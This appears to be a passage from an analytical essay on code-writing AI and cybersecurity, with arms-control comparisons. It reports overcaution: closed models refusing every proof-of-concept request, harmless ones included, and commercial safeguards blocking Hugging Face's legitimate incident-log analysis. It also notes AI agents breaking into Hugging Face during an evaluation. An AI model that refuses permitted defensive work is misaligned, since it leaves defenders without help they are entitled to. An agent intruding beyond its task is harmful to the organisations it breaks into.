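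All five models refused every request for a proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts had scored as fairly harmless. GPT-6 Astra did best among them because it accepted 425 of the 430 requests for security analysis. It therefore behaved almost exactly like a rule that allows all analysis and refuses everything else. Saebo and colleagues calculated that this rule would score 0.733 on their measure of refusal quality, where 1 is perfect. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.724, the closest any model came. Such a rule doesn't require an AI classifier, and it blocks the demonstration that a maintainer usually wants before writing a patch.

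The other two closed models accepted some proofs of concept but were bad at telling safe ones from risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe ones and 13% of the risky ones. Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the safe ones (93.0%) than of the risky ones (75.8%).

Opus 5.5 accepted the fewest safe requests. It refused every request for a proof of concept and about half of the requests to find flaws in source code. Anthropic had allowed every user of Opus 5 to do this kind of analysis, and had said in the system card for Fable 5.1 that its policy permitted inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability. The policy may have changed for Opus 5.5, or its safety margin may have caught the requests. The figure also overstates what users lose, because the benchmark records a refusal whenever Anthropic's safeguards pass a request from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, even though the user may still get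 a good answer.

Safeguards around the closed models accounted for 99.5% of their 5,614 refusals, either through the provider's filters blocking the request or through a transfer to another model. The models themselves declined in only a few cases. GPT-6 Astra's filter stopped nearly all its refused requests before the model had done any work. Opus 4.8 had processed about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal, so its filter had far more information, but it was worse than GPT-6 Astra's at separating safe proofs of concept from risky ones.

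The other three models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro and GLM 5.3, were open-weight. Together they refused 15 of 3,870 requests. On tasks the researchers could check automatically, these models completed 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. They were more useful to defenders than most of the closed models were, and about as useful to attackers as to defenders.

Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once, so small differences between models may not be reliable. But five models refused every proof of concept, which is too consistent for the single run to matter.

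### Whether a stated purpose helps

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether it helped for users to explain who they were or why they were asking. They tried this on five models with 50 of the tasks, adding to the request a statement that the user was a student, belonged to the software's security team, had written authorisation for a penetration test, or was running a benchmark.

The explanations made little difference to GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek. Opus 5.5 accepted fewer safe requests when they came with an explanation, between 37.0% and 50.7%, compared with 53.4% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, with its refusal rate falling from 54.5% without an explanation to between 20.8% and 50.6% with one.

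No model used the statements of authorisation to separate safe requests from risky ones more accurately. Developers are probably right to ignore these statements, because if they unlocked the model, attackers would make them too, and they would soon be useless as evidence. The fourth premise is therefore largely right that an honest tester cannot prove permission within the conversation. But it goes too far if it means that the text of a request is useless. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards accepted nearly every request for analysis and refused every request for an exploit, and almost all their errors were on the proofs of concept in between.

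### What the errors cost defenders

Safeguards can also make a model slightly worse at work unrelated to attacks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and scientific tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain part of the gap. Safeguards for biology may also explain some of it, since the tasks include computational biology.

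In another test in the same system card, teams of agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its manual. The safeguards switched at least one step to Opus 5 in 72% of the runs, though the switched steps made up under 1% of all steps. The safeguards may have been triggered in so many runs because the task involves compiled programs.

Safeguards can lead security workers to forgo several generations of model improvements. Krell, a practitioner at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still uses Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code.

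The best-documented case is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents broke into part of its systems and took thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, which the services' safeguards blocked.

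Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attack came from OpenAI's own models during an internal security evaluation.

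Anthropic puts both log analysis and incident response in its benign tier, so these refusals were mistakes by its own standard. They are understandable, because a log of an attack consists largely of the attacker's commands, and a classifier that looks for such commands will flag the log.

The damage was limited because Hugging Face had a substitute and the computers to run it on, which many organisations would not have. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful. The company said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack.

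## How nuclear, chemical and biological research handled the problem

Governments were trying to permit the good uses of dangerous knowledge and prevent the bad ones long before code-writing AI existed. Nuclear power, industrial chemistry and research on infectious diseases can all contribute to weapons, and few countries want to give any of them up. The controls on these three fields and their results differ a good deal.

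*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of arms control across 24 technologies, traces much of the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the uses look alike, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but they are reluctant to allow them when the technology is widely used, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many other things.

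Both properties can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans could now tell them apart from a distance, so they dropped their demand for inspections and signed agreements limiting the missiles. Spacecraft, however, became harder to tell apart from weapons. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

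### Nuclear: the same plant, but material that inspectors can count

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form of the element that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238, and the same plant can produce uranium for reactors or for weapons.

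A plant that has enriched uranium to 5% for reactor fuel has already done most of the work needed to reach 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To bring those 7 up to 5% of the total, the plant has to remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238. Reaching 20% means removing another 105, and going from 20% to 90% takes only about 27 more.

Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in their waste, so engineers use a more exact measure, the separative work unit (SWU). FAS's *Uranium Production*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the formula

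SWU = *W*·V(*x*<sub>w</sub>) + *P*·V(*x*<sub>p</sub>) − *F*·V(*x*<sub>f</sub>), where V(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) ln((1 − *x*)/*x*).

*F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of the feed, product and waste in kilograms, and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. The table applies the formula to one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 | Uranium needed at this level | Work done so far | Share of all the work |
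|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

These shares match the published rules of thumb. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, puts enrichment to 5% at 70% of the effort needed to make weapons-grade uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts enrichment to 20% at about 90% of that effort. The last steps take little effort because so little material is left to process.

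The two uses still differ in the material itself. Uranium enriched to 5% cannot explode. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* puts the threshold for a theoretically possible, though hardly practical, explosive near 20%. An inspector with a sample and the right instrument can measure the difference, even if the building looks the same for both uses.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They may still enrich uranium, but they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what they do with it. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, is enough for a first weapon, so it looks for losses on that scale. This accounting works because the material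 is hard to make and nobody can copy it, so any material taken from a store will be missing from it.

Governments accepted these visits partly because nuclear technology has few uses. As Vaynman and Volpe point out, someone who inspects a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

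The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb. The superpowers deserve some of the credit because they put pressure on other countries and protected their allies.

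Inspections have also failed in ways that matter for other fields. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had been checking the material Iraq declared. In Iran, inspectors measured and reported the uranium stockpile but had no power to stop the country from building it up. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the formula above means about 98% of the work was complete.

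### Chemical: a ban on purposes

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser made with this process now helps to feed roughly half the world's population. The process also let Germany keep making explosives in the First World War when it could no longer import nitrates. In April 1915 Haber supervised the German army's release of chlorine gas at Ypres, in Belgium. Chlorine also disinfects drinking water, and phosgene, another gas from that war, is used to make plastics.

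Peaceful and hostile chemistry share substances, factories and trained people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided this problem by banning only the use of chemical weapons in war, because other countries were likely to notice their use. Countries could still make and store them, and several built up large stocks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, so it had to define them. A list of forbidden poisons would not have worked. Including chlorine would have shut down waterworks, while leaving it out would have let armies fill shells with it. Chemists could also have invented poisons that were not on the list.

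The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a rule called the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but an army breaks the treaty if it puts even a small fraction of that into shells. A defence laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but several tonnes would be far more than the tests require.

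Quantity helps here because it is easier to observe than intent. The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, mainly to guide inspections. For the most dangerous group, which includes sarin and mustard gas, a country may hold no more than one tonne in total for permitted purposes. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the schedules. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, no schedule named it, but it was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion. Member countries added the Novichok agents to the schedules the following year.

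By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, later dropped chlorine on its own towns, according to international investigators. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, which made those attacks plainly illegal, but it could not prevent them because no inspection system can keep chlorine from a government that needs it to treat drinking water.

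Vaynman and Volpe describe chemistry as a mixed case. Chemical weapons belong to a few specialised military units, so inspecting them reveals little else about an army. But the chemical industry is tied to nearly every other industry, and companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

### Biology: whether to publish

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans by purpose and quantity, but it has no inspectors. Quantity means less in biology because a laboratory can grow a large stock of microbes from a tiny sample. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as the one agreement states reached on a technology that was both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, and they consider it flawed because of problems with verification.

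Because biology offered so little material to count, attention turned to the research itself. In 2001 a group of Australian scientists, including Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, published a study of mousepox, a virus related to smallpox that infects mice. They had been trying to make mice infertile to control them as pests, but their altered virus killed mice that should have survived it, including some vaccinated ones. Critics feared that someone would try the same thing with smallpox. Defenders answered that much of the relevant knowledge was already in print and that other scientists needed the warning.

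The scientists who ran this experiment had good intentions. The danger lay in the result, so asking about their intentions would not have revealed it. In 2003 the editors of several leading journals agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject a paper for security reasons.

In 2004, a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that might make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread. The Fink report moved the focus of policy from materials to research. The system it proposed relied mainly on scientists to police themselves, through local committees, journal editors and a new national advisory board.

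The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases. In December the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

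Those who wanted to hold back the details argued that a pandemic could kill millions of people and that few readers needed a method for making the virus. Those who wanted to publish argued that health officials could use the details to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists could check the results. Holding back the details would also have required someone to decide which researchers could see them, and then to keep them secret among hundreds of people in many countries. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 saw no way to set up such a system quickly, and most preferred full publication.

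The advisory board looked at revised versions of the papers in March and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year. Influenza researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused this type of work. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause lasted until January 2013 and that new US rules on such work followed in February.

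The dispute showed that publication is a late stage at which to control research. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and colleagues had heard about the results. Later US policy has therefore focused on whether to fund an experiment.

### US policy from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the White House widened the range of experiments that needed special review, though *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (*Science*, 2024) reported that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2024). Scientists who worried about impeding useful research were also largely optimistic.

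The policy was to take effect in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024), but that same month President Trump ordered a replacement. His order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a disease agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. Most of the seven categories that the Fink committee treated as reasons for review are now among these outcomes. If an experiment only might lead to such an outcome, an independent board must confirm that it falls outside the ban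 before an agency can fund it.

The drafters describe the policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It covers any biological agent, so researchers can't avoid it by choosing an unlisted microbe. But they now have to judge, before they start, whether a bad outcome is a substantial risk or merely possible, which the mousepox team would have found difficult. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result of the banned kind may lose federal funding for up to five years.

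Lipsitch was less happy with the new policy, telling Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert who had welcomed much of the 2024 policy, thought the new one was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between banned and reviewable work ambiguous.

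Vague rules can delay research even before anyone enforces them. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, said that projects flagged since 2025 would stay paused until the agency issued its own requirements, which were due in mid-November. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

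The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. A scientist may design a dangerous organism on a computer, but the restrictions apply when a proposal includes plans to make it. It is sensible to place the control there because making the organism requires physical material that somebody has to supply.

A second policy, issued on 5 November 2026, deals with the supply of custom-made DNA, which many laboratories order from commercial suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) for dangerous sequences. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory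 will have to refuse jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised. The purchasing rules take effect in July 2027 for DNA and in October 2027 for the machines, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. Private buyers are exempt from both this policy and the ban on funding, which leaves a large gap.

### Code models under the same two tests

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, and they place both cyber weapons and modern biotechnology in it. The table gives their assessments.

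| | Can observers tell the uses apart? | How widely integrated? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Little | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Nuclear material | Not without inspections | Little | A ban on new nuclear states, with intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | Not without inspections | Weapons little, industry deeply | A full ban, with inspections that protect trade secrets |
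| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Deeply | A ban without inspections |
| Cyber weapons | No | Deeply | No arms control agreement |

A code model probably does worse on the first test, distinguishability, than anything in the table. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how people develop it, how they deploy it and how fast they can convert it between uses. A code model has no physical features that show what it is for. If Anthropic's account of Opus 5 is right, ordinary development produces the offensive skill too. A penetration tester and a criminal may deploy the model in the same way, and converting it takes one new instruction. It is also deeply integrated, since companies use the same models for ordinary programming.

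Vaynman and Volpe expect international controls on military AI to fail for these reasons. But their theory is about governments that have to monitor each other from outside, whereas the developer of a closed model can see every request, much like an inspector who lives in the plant. This access makes safeguard classifiers possible, though they are imperfect. Monitoring also has the drawback that the theory predicts, because a company that sends its code to a provider reveals its own weaknesses. The company can avoid this by running an open-weight model itself, but then the developer can't see its requests.

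The nuclear comparison fails when it comes to controlling material. Training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count to some extent. But a thief can copy a finished model and leave the original in place, so an audit would find nothing missing. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it, and those chips also have other uses.

The general purpose criterion carries over better, because it accepts that one substance can be innocent or criminal depending on its use. Laws against computer intrusion work in a similar way when they punish unauthorised access rather than the skill itself. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone, regulating behaviour instead of capability, but they admit that governments can then respond only after the damage is done. Chemical inspectors also have quantity as their best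 evidence of purpose, since nobody needs tonnes of nerve agent to test a gas mask. Quantity does not help distinguish a security tester from a thief, because each needs only one working exploit.

Biology is the closest match because the danger also comes from knowledge that many people need for good reasons. But a biologist with a dangerous design still has to obtain DNA, grow an organism and keep it alive, and suppliers can refuse to help. An exploit is ready to use as soon as the model has written it, so an exemption for computational work, which makes sense in biology, would exempt everything in software.

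Software is in one respect easier to protect than people, because when someone publishes a flaw in a program, its maintainers can write a repair and send it to millions of machines. The flaw becomes less useful to attackers as more machines install the repair. Nobody could have immunized the world's population in the same way after the H5N1 papers came out. Security researchers therefore have a better case for publishing than virologists do, provided the repair comes first and people install it within the few hours that attackers with a capable model may need to work out the flaw.

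## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the shared skill

A skill useful to both attackers and defenders can help one more than the other. A code model may find a missing length check in a server program as quickly for an intruder as for the maintainer. But the intruder can exploit the flaw the same night on any server that runs the program, while the maintainer has to write a fix that doesn't break older clients, publish it, and wait for thousands of server operators to install it.

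The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The term comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb holds that an invading army needs three times as many soldiers as the defending one. Many people think attackers have the advantage in computer security, but Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no consensus. This is partly because the balance can mean several things, including how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, and how much inconvenience defenders accept to prevent them. Lohn therefore asks which way AI will shift the current balance, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

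### Where the two sides differ

Lohn drew on earlier writing to collect nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders. The best known is that an attacker needs only one flaw. A company that keeps 99% of its 1,000 internet-facing machines up to date still has ten that an intruder can use, and AI makes it easy to try all 1,000.

Attackers still have more to do after they get in, though. Taking over The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, requires 32 steps. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting somebody, an intruder would complete all 32 unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Defenders can watch their own networks, and one alarm may be enough to stop an attack if someone is there to respond.

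Defenders also own the code, so they can have a model examine every change before release, when few attackers have seen it. A flaw they catch at that stage needs no patch, no announcement and no effort from users. This does little for software already released, such as the program in an old router that nobody will rewrite.

After a patch is published, defenders depend on other people to install it, while an attacker with a capable model may need only hours to turn it into an exploit.

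Attackers can also tolerate a much higher failure rate than defenders. Suppose an attacker's AI agent tries to break into 1,000 companies and succeeds with 2% of them. The attacker has 20 break-ins and has lost little on the other 980 attempts. If a defender's agent installs patches on 1,000 machines and gets 98% of them right, the defender is left with 20 broken machines, one of which may run a hospital ward.

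### What happens when both sides search harder

AI lets attackers and defenders search more extensively for software flaws with the same money. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws to study what happens when both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment helps attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

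Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, an average of 10 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
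|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9% |

The attacker and defender are equally skilled in every row, but as their skill rises, the attacker's position first improves and then gets much worse. When both are poor at searching, they rarely find the same flaw, so most of what the attacker finds is still open. That changes once both are excellent, because the defender has already closed nearly every flaw.

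The example assumes that every repair reaches the machine under attack. If only a share *q* of them do, the attacker can use 10 × *p* × (1 − *qp*) flaws on average. As both sides become more skilled, that number eventually falls only if *q* is more than one half, so better searching ends up helping defenders only if most repairs arrive. If exactly half arrive, the number of usable flaws keeps rising, from about 1 to 5.

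Real software differs from the example in two other ways. Attackers and defenders may use similar models and find many of the same flaws, which would leave attackers fewer that defenders have missed. But programmers keep adding code with new flaws, so there will always be more to find unless programmers catch them before release.

### Earlier arguments over publishing

Security professionals have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether publishing offensive knowledge helps or hurts. People who found a flaw then usually reported it privately to the software's maker or to CERT, a US coordination centre founded in 1988. Critics complained that companies left reported flaws unfixed for years because customers didn't know about them. From 1993, a mailing list called Bugtraq published the details, sometimes with a working exploit, a practice known as full disclosure. Supporters said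 that publicity forced companies to act and let administrators protect themselves in the meantime. Opponents said it armed people who could never have found the flaws themselves. After several destructive worms in 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft called full disclosure "information anarchy".

Later research supported both sides of the disclosure debate. Ashish Arora and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But an earlier study by Arora and others, which used machines set up to attract attacks, found that attacks jumped when a patch appeared for a previously secret flaw. Most of the industry settled on a compromise in which the finder tells the maintainer about the flaw privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when it passes.

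The argument over tools took a similar course. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned the computers on a network for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins by people with no skill, and newspapers compared the release to handing out weapons. Scanning one's own network became routine, and nobody could trace a wave of break-ins to SATAN. That is weak evidence that the tool did no harm, since few victims in 1995 noticed or reported break-ins. The free scanner did not make administrators close the holes either. When Farmer surveyed about 2,200 internet sites in late 1996, he found serious weaknesses in well over half of the prominent ones.

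Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, went further than SATAN because it carried out attacks. The user picks an exploit from a library and chooses what it should do after it succeeds, and the toolkit combines the two. Critics again expected unskilled criminals to benefit, and this time they were partly right. Penetration testers adopted Metasploit as a standard tool, but criminals use it too. In 2019, Jay Jacobs and colleagues built a system for predicting which flaws attackers will exploit and found that ready-made exploit code was one of the stronger warning signs. Some of that link may exist because toolmakers and criminals prefer the same flaws.

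These precedents apply only partly to code models. SATAN checked for publicly known weaknesses that had known remedies, so an administrator could run it and fix everything it found right away. A code model can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

AI has also upset the compromise over deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers get before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for others. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic reasons that the 90-day window rested on the assumption that a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw within months, and it now sees such rediscoveries more often. Secrecy then protects users for less time, which is the old argument for full disclosure. If a maintainer can't meet the deadline, the flaw will become public before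 it is repaired, though Anthropic says it will negotiate when a repair is unusually hard to deploy.

### Publishing a weakness that nobody can patch

Deciding whether to publish a weakness is harder in cryptography, because patching code can't fix a flaw in the underlying mathematics. Replacing an encryption method means changing standards, software and devices worldwide. Anthropic faced this decision in November 2026, when it had new results on lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers.

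Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The reviewers belong to CIRG, a 21-member group that advises on how to disclose a cryptographic break and whom to tell. Their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also appeared on 30 November.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, a type that underlies several US standards. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the attacker's work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. In a simplified example, a designer doubles the problem size *n* from 1,024 to 2,048. Work that grows as 2ⁿ would rise from 2¹⁰²⁴ steps to 2²⁰⁴⁸, but work that grows as *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* would rise only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. Making the problem larger therefore adds far less security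 than the designer expected.

At the standards' present size, however, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible. CIRG calls the attack's scale "galactic". Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit.

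Publication therefore gave attackers nothing they could use soon, and it gave defenders a reason to prepare. The early warning is very useful because replacing methods takes years. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, and it advised defenders to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods, choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and make each one easy to replace.

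This case was easy because the attack didn't work on systems in use. If it had, the paper would have exposed them long before anyone could replace them. Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) also avoided that dilemma. It described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, neither of which affected systems in service.

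### Three forecasts

The security researcher Joshua Saxe wants defenders to have the best models without restriction. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that what matters is who adopts new capabilities and how fast. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before release. He argues that they also have more to gain, because AI adds little for skilled, well-funded attackers who can already get into any organisation they like, while defenders are losing and have every reason to try something new.

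Like Zhuo and colleagues, Saxe argues that restrictions on closed models do little to hinder attackers, who avoid services that monitor them and can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind. He would make closed models widely available but keep monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response in place. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would make attackers more capable, but he thinks it would be more dangerous for democracies to run their computers on models that China controls.

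His point covers only skilled teams. A novice may gain a great deal from a code model, even if an expert who could already break in gains little.

Dave Chismon, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon started with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender often can't tell whether an action has made anything safer, and has to act on a live system, where a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each step and answer for it, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work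 in the same way attackers can".

Chismon's argument is stronger for networks in daily use than for code that hasn't shipped, where a crash reveals a flaw to the maintainer as clearly as to an attacker and a failed repair harms nobody. Much of Saxe's optimism concerns that earlier stage, so the two disagree less than their headlines suggest. Chismon also advises defenders to start using AI now for low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

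Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that attackers could benefit more in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". In the long run, they expect defenders to gain more by fixing bugs before new code ships. They cite fuzzers as a precedent. Large-scale fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but are now an essential defensive tool. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result follows the same pattern, with attackers gaining first and defenders later. Anthropic's forecast gives no date for the change, however, so a bad year for defenders would not refute it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in selling the models that it expects defenders to need.

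### Flaws found

By mid-November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers reported in *Google* (Greig, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models (*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Krebs on Security, October 2026).

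A rising count of recorded flaws mostly reflects defenders' work. Many of the flaws had existed for years, and each was recorded because somebody reported it. The count leaves out flaws that attackers found and kept secret, so it can't show which side is finding more.

Anthropic's best-known effort to find software flaws is Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations the company's strongest models to search for them. The company itself also reports flaws in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, credits Anthropic with 442 catalogued vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total.

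### Flaws fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that it has found in open-source projects. VulnCheck compared two versions of it.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic's models reported nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while the number of fixes in the ledger rose by 15. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck wrote that 217 fixes for 37,966 findings looked like "a staggering failure".

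Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the total at 5,276, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these and received reports of 4,866 more, and Anthropic had not yet reported the other 193. This total is a fairer basis for comparison than the 37,966 candidates, most of which no person has checked. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, according to *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026).

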